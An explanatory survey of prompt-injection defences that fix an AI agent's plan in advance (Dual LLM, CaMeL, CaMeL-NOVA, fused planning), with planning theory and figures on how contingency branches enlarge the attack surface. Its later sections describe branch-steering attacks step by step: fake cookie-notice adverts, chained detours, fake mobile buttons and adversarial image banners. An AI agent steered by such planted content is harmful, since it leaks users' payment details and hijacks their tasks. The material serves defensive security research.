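# Contingency branches and attack surface in AI agent plans fixed in advance

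## Agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted data

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search a mailbox, open web pages, place orders or send messages on a user's behalf. Most agents choose each action after reading the result of the previous one. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to influence its next action. One family of defences blocks this route by making the agent write its whole plan, as a program of actions, conditions and loops, before it reads any web page, email or tool result. Such a program is called a *committed plan*.

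A committed plan stops if something it assumed turns out to be false, for example because a product sells out, a consent banner covers the page, or a payment fails. The usual remedy is to add *contingency branches*, parts of the plan that run only if a stated condition holds at run time. But the agent checks the condition by looking at the outside world, and an attacker may control part of what it sees. Adding branches so that a plan fails less often may therefore give an attacker authorized paths to choose from. Whether it does depends on what a committed plan guarantees.

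### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection at first meant a user typing instructions that override those an application's developer gave the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that someone other than the user can also attack a model by planting instructions in data it later retrieves, such as a public web page, an email or an imported code library. They named this technique *indirect prompt injection*. They found that instructions on a web page took effect when the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page, even if the text was invisible to human visitors.

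The weakness arises because language models receive the user's request and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens. Willison, who named prompt injection, knew of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

An ordinary agent faces this problem at every step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a ReAct-style loop, in which a single model repeatedly observes, reasons and picks the next action. Suppose a user wants a summary of the inbox. On the first turn, the model receives the request and chooses to open the latest email. On the second, it receives the request and the email together. If the email contains an instruction to forward all files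 to a stranger, that instruction is now part of the text the model uses to choose its next action, and the attacker gets another opportunity on each later turn.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. To summarize an email, the privileged model first instructs the controller to fetch the latest message and store it as $VAR1. It then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2. Throughout, the privileged model handles only the variable names and never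 receives the text of the email or the summary.

The privileged model in this proposal still works one step at a time, and Willison lets it see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. The check doesn't establish that the category is correct, so an attacker can still write an email that the quarantined model classes as urgent, and the privileged model will then choose its next action based on that label. The same problem arises wherever a plan branches on the quarantined model's output.

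CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by fixing the whole plan before any of it runs. Its *planner* (the privileged model) turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, which a custom interpreter then runs. In Willison's example, a user wants to send Bob a meeting reminder and says that Bob's address is in the last email. The program makes three calls. The first fetches the email, the second uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address and accepts only text in the format of an email address, and the third sends the reminder to whatever address the second returned.

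| Component | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Single model in a ReAct-style loop | The request and every result so far | The next action |
| Planner | The request and descriptions of the tools | The committed plan |
| Interpreter | The committed plan and the current values of its variables | Tool calls and questions for the quarantined model, as the plan prescribes |
| Quarantined model | A question from the plan and some untrusted data | A value, such as a number, an address or a yes/no answer |

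Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the simplest member of this family as *plan-then-execute*, in which the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls and then executes it. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss at an address already in the plan. A poisoned calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email to say anything. CaMeL follows a more general pattern, *code-then-execute*, in which the agent writes a program instead of a list.

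Systems differ in how strictly they fix the plan. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner runs exactly once per request, and the interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder steps. If the plan fails a safety check, the system abandons the request instead of letting the planner try again, because repeated revision would give hostile content a way to influence planning. SPA's planning language still includes branches and loops.

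Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their patterns on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A fixed list of calls satisfies this principle fairly well, since the same calls run whatever the data contain. It is less clear whether a program does. If an answer from the quarantined model determines whether an email is sent, untrusted input has triggered the email, even though the planner wrote the line that sends it.

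### A plan for buying toner

A small example makes this concrete. A user asks for toner from Supplier A for at most $200, and names Supplier B as the place to go if Supplier A has none. The planner, which has seen neither supplier's website, writes:

```
page     = open_page(SUPPLIER_A, "toner")
in_stock = quarantined(page, "Is the toner in stock?")      # yes or no
price    = quarantined(page, "What is the price?")          # a number

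if in_stock == no:                                          # Branch 1
    order("toner", SUPPLIER_B)         # under the same $200 limit
elif price <= 200:                                          # main path
    result = checkout("toner", SUPPLIER_A)
    placed = quarantined(result, "Did the order go through?")  # yes or no
    if placed == no:                                        # Branch 2
        contact = quarantined(page, "What is the contact address?")
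        send_email(contact, order_details + payment_details)
else:                                                       # Branch 3
    stop_and_ask_user()
```

If the quarantined model returns "yes" and 180, and the interpreter's order at Supplier A goes through, none of the three branches runs. Each `if` or `elif` line holds a *branch condition*, the test that decides which part of the plan runs next. Branch 2 is a *recovery branch*, a contingency branch that runs when an earlier step has failed. The user didn't ask for it, but a planner might plausibly add it because some suppliers take orders by email.

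### Control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity

The two guarantees take their names from conventional software security. In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) addressed attacks that hijack a running program, for instance by overflowing a memory buffer so that the program calls a function it was never meant to use. Their policy requires execution to follow a graph of permitted transitions drawn up in advance. It protects even against an adversary who fully controls the program's data memory, but they acknowledged that an exploit that stays within the graph still works.

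Castro, Costa and Harris addressed the remaining attacks, those on non-control data, in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006). Their technique determines how data may legitimately flow through a program and adds checks that enforce this as the program runs. Nobody had yet seen these attacks in the wild, but they expected them to become common as defences against control-flow attacks spread.

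An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it is guaranteed to execute only the actions and transitions in its committed plan. It has *data-flow integrity* if outcomes are guaranteed to stay within what the user authorized, even when untrusted data selects branches or fills in arguments. Zingrillo and colleagues define both terms similarly.

The toner plan shows how the first can hold while the second fails. Suppose an attacker buys an advertisement that appears on every page of Supplier A's website. The advertisement can't make the agent buy a laptop or delete the user's mail, because the plan includes neither action. But it can imitate a notice that the order failed and display a contact address. If the quarantined model treats both as genuine, the interpreter enters Branch 2 and emails the user's payment details to the attacker, even though every action and transition was in the plan. Foerster,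 Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, named this kind of attack *branch steering*. Zingrillo and colleagues later made it work in 65 of 74 attack configurations against that adaptation.

Data-flow integrity can fail even in a plan with no branches. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent pays an invoice through the right sequence of actions, but the money goes to an account number that the attacker wrote into the invoice. The attack needs only a false number, not an instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch it. The Bob example has the same weakness, since a poisoned email can supply the attacker's address as Bob's. To address this, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks tool calls against security policies. Branches also let the attacker influence which action runs, in addition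 to what goes into it.

Researchers disagree on what protecting data flow requires. Foerster and colleagues ask that untrusted data be unable to manipulate the arguments of calls or the values that drive conditional decisions. Read literally, this is a requirement the toner plan cannot meet, because the price on Supplier A's page has to drive the choice between buying and asking. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define data-flow integrity by provenance, with the system marking sensitive data when it reads them and blocking any call that would send them to an unauthorized destination. This covers the leaked payment details in Branch 2 but not a false out-of-stock notice that moves the order to Supplier B, because no sensitive data are leaked in that case.

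For such cases, Qu and colleagues add a separate property, *judgment integrity*. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on a request *q* given untrusted data *d*, and let *δ* be an insertion that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner. Judgment integrity requires that *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*). They credit CaMeL with full data-flow integrity, in their sense, but no judgment integrity. Boastful text in a product review meets the condition on *δ* because a careful reader would discount it. A forged stock notice that looks just like a real one would mislead even a careful reader, so it arguably falls outside the definition, and an agent could satisfy judgment integrity and still take Branch 1 because of false information.

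A definition based on outcomes avoids some of this trouble, but it requires stating what the user authorized. The user in the example allowed Supplier B only if Supplier A had no toner. On a strict reading, an order placed with Supplier B because of a forged notice is unauthorized. On a looser reading, it is authorized because the user named both suppliers. The choice of reading matters little in Branch 1, where the user gets toner for under $200 either way. In Branch 2, the outcome is unauthorized on any reading, because a request for toner doesn't include permission to send payment details to a stranger.

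### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls some of the content that the agent sees, such as an advertisement, a product review, a forum post, an incoming message or an entire website, but not the planner, the committed plan or the user's request. Foerster and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the user's task, knows which functions the plan can call and can roughly predict the plan. They consider this realistic because a given website supports only a limited set of tasks, the useful functions for reading and clicking are fairly standard, and many planners solve similar problems in similar ways. They also chose a worst case deliberately, because a defence that stops a well-informed attacker will stop an ignorant one. Zingrillo and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Their attacker cannot inspect the plan directly, but can watch how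 the agent behaves from outside and adapt.

This model leaves out two ways an attacker can reach the planner itself. As Willison warned in 2023, an attacker can trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request, which goes straight to the planner. A malicious tool can also bias the plan before any data arrive, because a planner normally reads the names and descriptions of its tools. An attacker with either kind of access can shape the plan itself and doesn't have to choose among existing branches.

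In their threat model, Foerster and colleagues treat any function that retrieves information from the environment as a possible way in for an attacker. They state that the attack surface, roughly the means by which an attacker can influence the system, expands as plans become more complex, but they do not measure this effect. The toner plan is consistent with their claim. It includes four questions for the quarantined model, about stock, price, the outcome of the order and the contact address, all of which serve its branches. A plan that went straight to checkout at Supplier A would need none of these questions, but it would buy the toner at $400.

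## Why a plan made in advance needs branches

A toner plan that goes straight to checkout fails because the planner has to write it without knowing the price. Researchers in automated planning, the field that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal, studied this problem long before language models and found two solutions. The agent can take actions that work whatever the facts turn out to be, or it can check the facts and act accordingly.

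### One sequence or several

Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, use an old puzzle to illustrate the choice between a plan with branches and one without. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside it. An agent that cannot see into the packages can dunk both. This is a *conformant plan*, a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal in every situation the planner considers possible. But if dunking a package clogs the toilet, the agent can dunk only one, and no fixed sequence is sure to work. If the agent could look inside the packages, it could follow a *contingent plan*, which branches on what the agent observes. It would look first and then dunk the package with the bomb.

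Smith and Weld favour contingent plans where checking is easy and acting is expensive or dangerous, and conformant plans, which need no checks, where checking is difficult. It may be hard to tell whether an instrument is sterile, for example, but easy to sterilize it. Some steps in a computer task also need no check. Typing a web address into the address bar works whether the browser shows a shop or an empty tab, so an attacker has no branch condition to falsify. Buying toner is different, because an agent that orders from both suppliers to be safe may pay twice.

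A branch also requires extra steps, because the agent has to get the information it needs to choose between options. In *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), Pryor and Collins describe Cassandra, a planner that writes each choice into the plan as an explicit decision step. Cassandra then plans how to acquire the knowledge for that decision, as it would for any other subgoal. In the toner plan, these extra steps are the questions about stock and price.

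How much a branch helps depends on how accurate the observation is. Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*, worked through the case of a factory robot that must ship sound widgets and reject flawed ones, where 30% of widgets are flawed. Without a branch, the robot can do no better than ship everything, which is right 70% of the time. With one inspection and one branch, it is right 97% of the time. It goes wrong only if the widget is flawed (probability 0.3) and the inspection misses the flaw (probability 0.1), so the plan succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. (These figures leave out a painting step that sometimes fails.)

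Suppose someone else controls the inspection report in the same example. If they make it always read "bad", the robot rejects everything and is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than having no branch. If they make it always state the opposite of the truth, the robot is never right. Draper and colleagues modelled noisy sensors with fixed error rates, and the 97% figure holds only for errors of that kind.

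### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

When an action can have more than one outcome, plans differ in what they guarantee. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three levels:

- A *weak* plan has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A *strong* plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions.
- A *strong cyclic* plan may repeat steps by trial and error. It always has a possibility of ending, and if it ends, it has reached the goal.

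Suppose the goal is to have toner on order. A plan that tries the checkout once is weak, because the checkout may fail. A plan that repeats the checkout until it goes through is strong cyclic if every attempt has a chance of success. If every supplier's website can fail, no strong plan exists for this goal. The user can make one possible by relaxing the goal to "toner is on order, or the agent has asked me what to do". Ending every failed path with a question to the user, as Branch 3 does, then makes the plan strong.

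Strong plans are preferable where they exist, and planning algorithms can favor them. The strong cyclic algorithm in Jensen and Veloso's *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* first looks for steps that are certain to make progress. If it finds none, it adds steps that might make progress. The finished plan guarantees progress in its strong parts but can loop elsewhere.

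### The fairness assumption

A strong cyclic plan relies on an assumption about how outcomes vary. It reaches the goal in every execution except unfair ones. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) defines an infinite execution as unfair if the agent returns to some state *s* infinitely often and takes the plan's prescribed action each time, but one of the states that action can lead to, *s*′, follows only finitely many times.

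For a retry loop, this means that a checkout that can succeed eventually will. The assumption is reasonable when failures are random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If a checkout fails half the time, ten failures in a row happen about once in a thousand runs. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) confirms that when the goal is only to reach some target state, the assumption about infinite executions and the assumption about probabilities are interchangeable.

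An attacker whose advertisement makes a checkout look like a failure can do so on every attempt, and a loop with no limit on attempts would then never end. If the planner sets a limit, the loop stops there and the interpreter moves on to whatever the planner wrote for that case, such as the email in Branch 2.

*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), which covers fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, describes a strong cyclic plan as one that reaches the goal if all actions are fair, and a strong plan as one that reaches it even if all actions are adversarial. A strong plan is not necessarily enough for an agent under attack, because strong planning lets the adversary choose what happens but assumes the agent still sees correctly what has happened. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* states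 the assumption that there is no uncertainty about the current state of the system.

Branch steering violates the assumption that the agent observes the true state of the world. A strong plan can cope with a supplier that runs out of toner at the worst possible moment. But it isn't guaranteed to work if an advertisement makes a well-stocked supplier look empty, because the agent then follows a branch meant for a different state.

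### Tolerating a limited number of faults

*Fault-tolerant planning* is a compromise between assuming fair outcomes and assuming hostile ones. Each action has a normal outcome and perhaps some faulty ones, and the plan is guaranteed to reach the goal if no more than a fixed number *k* of faults occur. This can be treated as strong planning with a counter that limits an adversary to *k* faulty outcomes, after which every action has its normal outcome. With *k* = 0 the planner ignores faults, and as *k* grows the problem approaches ordinary strong planning.

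The toner plan doesn't tolerate even one fault. If Supplier A has no toner and the order at Supplier B fails, the plan ends without getting any toner. The planner could fix this by adding a step that consults the user if the order at Supplier B fails.

Limiting the faults also limits the number of cases to plan for. In a plan of *n* steps where each step can fail at most once, the number of ways in which up to *k* steps can fail is

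C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* steps out of *n*. For ten steps, there are 11 cases with *k* = 1 and 56 with *k* = 2, against 1,024 with no limit. (This ignores faults in the recovery steps themselves.) If each step fails independently 1% of the time, more than two faults occur in only about one run in 9,000, so *k* = 2 would be a sensible choice. But that calculation concerns accidents. An attacker who can make two steps appear to fail can often make a third appear to fail too, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

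### How quickly branches multiply

If a plan makes *b* yes/no observations in sequence and continues differently after every combination of answers, it has 2^*b* endings, or *leaves*, because each observation doubles the number of paths. Ten observations give 1,024 leaves and require 1,023 tests, since each branching point in the tree needs its own. Many plans stay well below this maximum because some of their paths end early. The toner plan has three tests but only four leaves, because it stops testing once it turns to Supplier B or asks the user.

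A planner can also keep the tree small by letting branches rejoin. In the factory example, the robot notifies its supervisor after either shipping or rejecting the widget, so the plan needs only one notification step. Draper and colleagues presented this as an advance on earlier planners, whose branches could split but not merge. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) defines plans as graphs, which lets several branches lead to the same later step.

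Rejoining works when the remaining steps don't depend on which branch ran. For example, once the agent has dismissed a cookie banner, the rest of the task is the same as if the banner had never appeared. If all ten branches rejoin immediately, the plan needs only ten tests instead of 1,023. This makes the plan shorter to write and easier to review, but there are still up to 1,024 different routes through it.

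Finding a plan that is guaranteed to work is hard in all these settings. The table shows the computational complexity of deciding whether such a plan exists. Rintanen proved or collected the results in the first four rows, and the last is from Bonet's *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (2006).

| What the agent can observe | Branches | Deciding whether a plan exists |
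|---|---|---|
| No need to observe (known starting state, predictable actions) | None needed | PSPACE-complete |
| The whole state | Any number | EXP-complete |
| Nothing | None possible | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Any number | 2-EXP-complete |
| The whole state | At most *k* on any path | EXPSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description. EXP allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it, and a "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The complexity jumps when the agent can't see everything because it has to keep track of what might be true. With *n* yes/no facts, there are 2^*n* possible states, but 2^(2^*n*) possible sets of states that the agent might be in.

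Bonet showed that limiting the number of branches makes the problem harder, unless EXP and EXPSPACE are the same class. An agent that can branch after every action needs only a rule for what to do in each state. If it can branch only a few times, it must act for long stretches without reacting to anything, and each stretch must work for every state the agent might be in. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, had already developed an algorithm for finding the best plan with at most *k* branches, because some applications call for a strict limit. For a committed plan, such a limit would leave an attacker fewer branches to choose from, but in the worst case it would make planning harder.

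### Planning for an unseen screen

When a language model writes a plan, it writes a program that will probably work, but nobody proves that the program covers every case. How many branches the program needs depends largely on how much the planner can foresee.

CaMeL's first tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and chat through well-defined tools. A planner that calls a calendar tool there can predict what kind of result it will return. Screens are much less predictable, so a planner for an agent that uses a computer through its screen can't determine in advance where a button will be, whether a cookie banner will cover it, or even whether the browser will be open.

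In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues presented *CaMeL-NOVA*, their version of CaMeL for such agents. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", a method they explain to the planner in its system prompt. They developed it by studying successful plans, in which the agent tended to gather information about the screen and explicitly check the plan's assumptions before acting.

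In each cycle at run time, the interpreter first has the quarantined model describe the current screenshot or the elements of the page. It then calls `verify_hypothesis`, which has a quarantined model compare that description with a statement the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and return OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses this verdict to select a branch and carries out the clicks or typing in it. After an action, it checks whether the screen has changed, so that the plan can try something else if a click had no effect.

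One plan in the paper, written by GPT-5, is for the request to browse "the natural products database". The planner knows nothing about the starting screen. In outline, the plan runs as follows:

```
screen = describe("website, empty browser tab or desktop?")

if verify("a cookie banner is visible"):
    for wording in four_descriptions_of_the_accept_button:
        look for the button in the screenshot, then in the page elements
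        click it if found

if   verify(screen, "on a website"):    search this site, else the web
elif verify(screen, "on the desktop"):  open the browser, search the web
elif verify(screen, "on an empty tab"): search the web
else:                                   try the address bar anyway

check for a cookie banner again
look for a link to a suitable database
```

Several of these branches deal with routine obstacles unrelated to natural products. Foerster and colleagues put instructions for handling such obstacles in the system prompt, so that the planner can concentrate on the particular task. They also strongly advise the planner in the prompt to explore the current site first, because it tended to leave an open site too soon and search for other databases it knew from training. This advice applies to the task here, which begins on drugs.com, where the page the user wants is several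 links deep, under drugs listed by category.

### How many branches the plans contain

Foerster and colleagues compared three sets of plans. The first came from CaMeL-NOVA on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop applications such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. The second came from an unoptimized version of CaMeL on the same tasks, and the third from CaMeL on AgentDojo. They parsed each plan's code, counted every `if` statement as a branch, and traced the variables in each condition to see whether its result depended on output from the quarantined model. By this count, the toner plan has three branches, all of which depend on that model's output.

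| Average per plan | CaMeL-NOVA | Unoptimized version | CaMeL on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 213.3 | 71.6 | 51.8 |
| Tool calls | 41.1 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| Branches | 39.7 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Branches that depend on model output | 24.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Plans analysed | 886 | 886 | 242 |

CaMeL-NOVA plans have almost one branch per tool call, and more than ten times as many branches as AgentDojo plans. In any given run, about half of a plan's tool calls are on fallback paths that the interpreter does not take. Plans for Chrome average 52.3 branches, of which 33.7 depend on model output, while plans for LibreOffice Writer average 22.6, of which 12.0 depend on model output. Plans therefore have the most branches in the web browser, which is also where outsiders can most easily place content.

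Some of these branches do not handle unexpected events. About 9% of the conditions in CaMeL-NOVA plans involve only the program's own bookkeeping, such as recording that an earlier pass through a loop found the button. On AgentDojo the figure is 79.4%. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.9 out of 3.7 branches that supposedly depend on model output, unless the percentages are averaged over plans instead of calculated across all branches. Either way, AgentDojo plans contain few branches that an attacker could influence through the quarantined model.

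The number of routes through a plan depends on how its `if` statements are arranged as well as how many there are. Leaving loops aside, 24 two-way tests would give only 25 routes if each test after the first sat inside an earlier branch and no branches rejoined. If the tests came one after another and the branches rejoined after each test, there could be 2^24 routes, or nearly 17 million. CaMeL-NOVA plans mix both arrangements, since a plan usually continues with the same steps whether or not it had to deal with a cookie banner, but may split into branches that don't rejoin depending on the starting screen.

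### What the branches gain

Of 60 OSWorld tasks, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 within three attempts, and the unoptimized version completed 11. On the first attempt alone, they completed 25 and 4. Both versions used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained to operate computers, to read the screen.

Foerster and colleagues used the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had completed by itself, in a single attempt of at most 15 steps, when it could look at the screen before every action. Both versions of CaMeL faced the same tasks, so the comparison between them is fair. But 35 out of 60 is the share of an ordinary agent's successes that remain when the planner can't see the screen, so it is a poor estimate of the share of all desktop tasks that such a system can do.

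Across the 339 OSWorld tasks that were feasible to evaluate, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. UI-TARS without isolation completed 60 on its single attempt. Foerster and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but this compares three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one by UI-TARS. With one attempt each, CaMeL-NOVA, which had to plan in advance, did slightly worse, even though a much stronger model wrote its plans. Counting several attempts also overstates how well the system would work in practice, because it assumes that something can recognize which attempt succeeded. A failed attempt can also have effects that a later success doesn't undo, such as an order for the wrong toner that the user has to return.

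It is also unclear how much of the gain from 11 to 35 comes from the branches. The unoptimized version lacked `verify_hypothesis`, the instructions to observe and verify before acting, and the general advice on navigating websites and applications. The better prompt may have improved the main path as well as adding fallbacks. One could separate the two effects by removing the fallback branches from finished CaMeL-NOVA plans and rerunning the plans on the same tasks.

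The pattern of failures suggests that the branches matter. The unoptimized plans succeeded only at short, mostly self-contained tasks, such as changing a font size or installing a browser extension. On longer tasks, an early error carried over into later steps because the plan had no recovery branch. Foerster and colleagues also compared nine planner models from 2025 on 17 of the tasks, with five attempts each. GPT-5 completed 12 and the two weakest planners completed 4 each. The weaker planners often left out fallbacks for unexpected screens, but they also had poorer strategies for navigating complex applications.

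Better planners will foresee more, but some facts don't exist yet when the planner writes the plan. A planner can't work out from the user's request whether Supplier A will have toner in stock when the agent arrives, so it can only prepare for both cases.

Branches also can't help when the data determine which actions the task requires. If a user asks the agent to carry out whatever instructions are in the latest email, the planner would need a branch for every instruction the email might contain. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of separating planning from reading. For tasks between this extreme and a fully predictable one, they found that vague requests force the planner to allow for exponentially more possibilities, which costs more and lowers performance.

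### Merging several plans into one

Two plans for the same task often cover different problems. Foerster and colleagues generated three CaMeL-NOVA plans per task and compared the complete sequences of tool calls that each plan allowed. On average, a pair of plans shared only about 4% of these sequences. The measure is strict, since sequences that differ by one call count as distinct, but the low overlap helps explain why a second or third attempt often succeeds after the first fails.

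Zingrillo and colleagues used this variety in a method they call *fused planning*, which they tested in their own system, COBRA. The planner writes five plans from the same trusted request, each under a prompt that emphasizes a different strategy:

- use tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for websites and programs to make functions available to agents, whenever they can complete the task;
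- avoid those tools and work directly on the screen;
- follow the conventional route through the menus;
- check that each step is feasible before acting;
- verify progress after each step.

A final call to the planner merges the five into one program that keeps their alternative routes and fallbacks. Untrusted data never enter the process, so the result is still a committed plan.

The method was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds MCP tools, with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS reading the screen. Standard planning completed 78 tasks on the first attempt and another 55 on the second to fifth attempts. Fused planning completed the same 78 tasks plus 27 of the other 55 on the first attempt, for a total of 105. That is 28 fewer than standard planning completed within five attempts, and the 105 include no task that standard planning failed all five times.

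The results varied between applications, although the numbers are small. Fused planning recovered 6 of the 8 later successes in GIMP, but only 2 of 7 in Chrome and 1 of 6 among tasks that involved several applications. Merging itself may lose some successes, for instance if an early route in the merged program changes the screen so that a later route no longer works. A merged plan also can't be corrected after a failed attempt shows which assumption was wrong, but that doesn't seem to explain the losses, because the separate attempts in standard planning don't use information from one another either.

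Fused planning used about 150,000 planner tokens per task and cost $0.59, compared with 73,000 tokens and $0.33 for standard planning with its retries. It merges five plans into one, so a single run can use the fallbacks from all five, whereas five separate attempts would each have only their own plan's fallbacks.

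## How an attacker steers an agent into a chosen branch

To steer an agent into a fallback, an attacker only has to change a page so that the quarantined model returns a false value.

### The fake cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL-NOVA with an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice. Where European privacy law applies, websites have to ask visitors for consent to cookies, and the notice may block the rest of the page. Browser plans therefore include a branch for dismissing it. A sample of this routine in the paper works as follows:

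1. The quarantined model describes the current screen.
2. A second call compares this description with the statement that a cookie or privacy notice with an accept button is visible.
3. If the verdict is OK, the interpreter enters the branch and works through four descriptions of the button, such as an "I agree" button in a cookie popup.
4. For each description, it calls `find`, which asks the quarantined model where the button is on the screenshot. If that fails, it searches the list of page elements instead.
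5. It clicks the position it gets back and, unless the click fails, records that it has dealt with the notice.

Suppose the attacker buys a banner on the page where the agent starts and makes it look like a cookie notice. The description in step 1 mentions a cookie notice, so the comparison in step 2 returns OK. In step 4, `find` returns a position inside the advertisement, and the click in step 5 follows the advertisement's link to the attacker's page. All of these actions are in the plan. CaMeL-NOVA checks after a click whether the screen has changed, but this check is meant to catch clicks that had no effect, and this click passes it because opening the link changes the screen.

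If the page also has a real cookie notice, the branch condition is already true, and the attacker only needs `find` to choose the fake button over the real one. The attack can therefore work by making the branch condition wrongly evaluate as true, by making `find` return the fake button's position, or by doing both.

After the click, the rest of the plan runs on the wrong site. In the plan for browsing the natural products database, the interpreter confirms that the browser is showing a website before it deals with cookies, and relies on that check afterwards. It would next find the site's search box and enter the query, and the attacker would control the results.

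Whether the attack works depends on the advertisement's format and on how the plan handles cookies. Foerster and colleagues tried two common formats. In a static Google banner, the advertiser supplies only an image and a link. In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser supplies code, so it can add text and buttons that also appear in the list of page elements. The attack always worked when the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the sample. It failed against some plans that handled cookies differently. For instance, a static banner failed when the plan searched the page elements only for buttons, because that format can't contain one.

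### Detours and delays

In the simplest version, the first advertisement links straight to the attacker's page. Sites that host advertising usually check where the links lead, and would block this one. The attacker can avoid this by using a harmless intermediate site that does not check its own banners. A fake notice on the first page sends the agent to the intermediate site, and another fake notice there sends it to the attacker's page. This works only if the plan includes at least two cookie checks, and Foerster and colleagues expect at least two whenever a task involves more than two web pages. More checks allow a longer chain.

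The detour works because the quarantined model answers each call to `find` from the current screen. The planner may have written the second cookie check for a page of search results, but the check runs the same way on a site the agent reached through the attacker's link.

In the delayed version, the attacker leaves the first page alone and puts the first fake notice on a page the agent is likely to visit later. The agent then goes astray well into the task, which makes the attack harder to notice. This version is also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to predict both that the agent will check for cookies and where it will go.

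### Why common routines are the easiest targets

To exploit a particular branch, an attacker has to guess that it exists and roughly how the planner worded its condition. This is difficult for most of a CaMeL-NOVA plan because two plans for the same task share few complete sequences of tool calls. But plans for the same Chrome task use tools in very similar proportions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical proportions.

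Cookie handling is one of these building blocks. It appears in almost every browser task, and the planner's system prompt describes how to do it, so an attacker can prepare a fake cookie notice without knowing what the user asked for.

A common routine may also run several times in one task. The natural products plan checks for cookie notices at the start, after searching and on the database's own site. If a fake notice appeared at every check and each had an independent probability *p* of fooling the agent, the chance of fooling it at least once in *n* checks would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.3 and three checks, that is about 66%. The true figure is probably lower if the same advertisement appears each time, because a model that detects a fake once is likely to detect it again.

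Finally, a common routine has to tolerate variation. Cookie notices differ in wording and layout, so the sample routine tries four descriptions and can search for each in two ways. Each of these eight searches makes the agent more likely to find a genuine button, but also gives a fake one another chance to match.

The same reasoning applies to other steps before the real task, such as checking a login or dismissing a welcome screen. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that operate mobile apps. In a cloud storage app, the attacker adds a message that sharing is locked, a fake OK button, and a second message telling the user to tap OK to enable sharing. The agent concludes that it has to press the button before it can use the app. The researchers optimized altered screens for an app's common tasks, but the screens also worked when the user asked for something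 the app doesn't support. This suggests that this kind of attack doesn't depend on predicting the request.

### Altering an image

A person could easily see that the fake cookie notice sits inside an advertisement. The second attack by Foerster and colleagues uses a banner that looks like random noise. They used the internal workings of the quarantined model to compute a pattern of pixels that changes its answer to a question about the rest of the page. The agent never clicked the banner, but when the plan called for the natural products link on drugs.com, the model returned the position of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug counted as a natural product.

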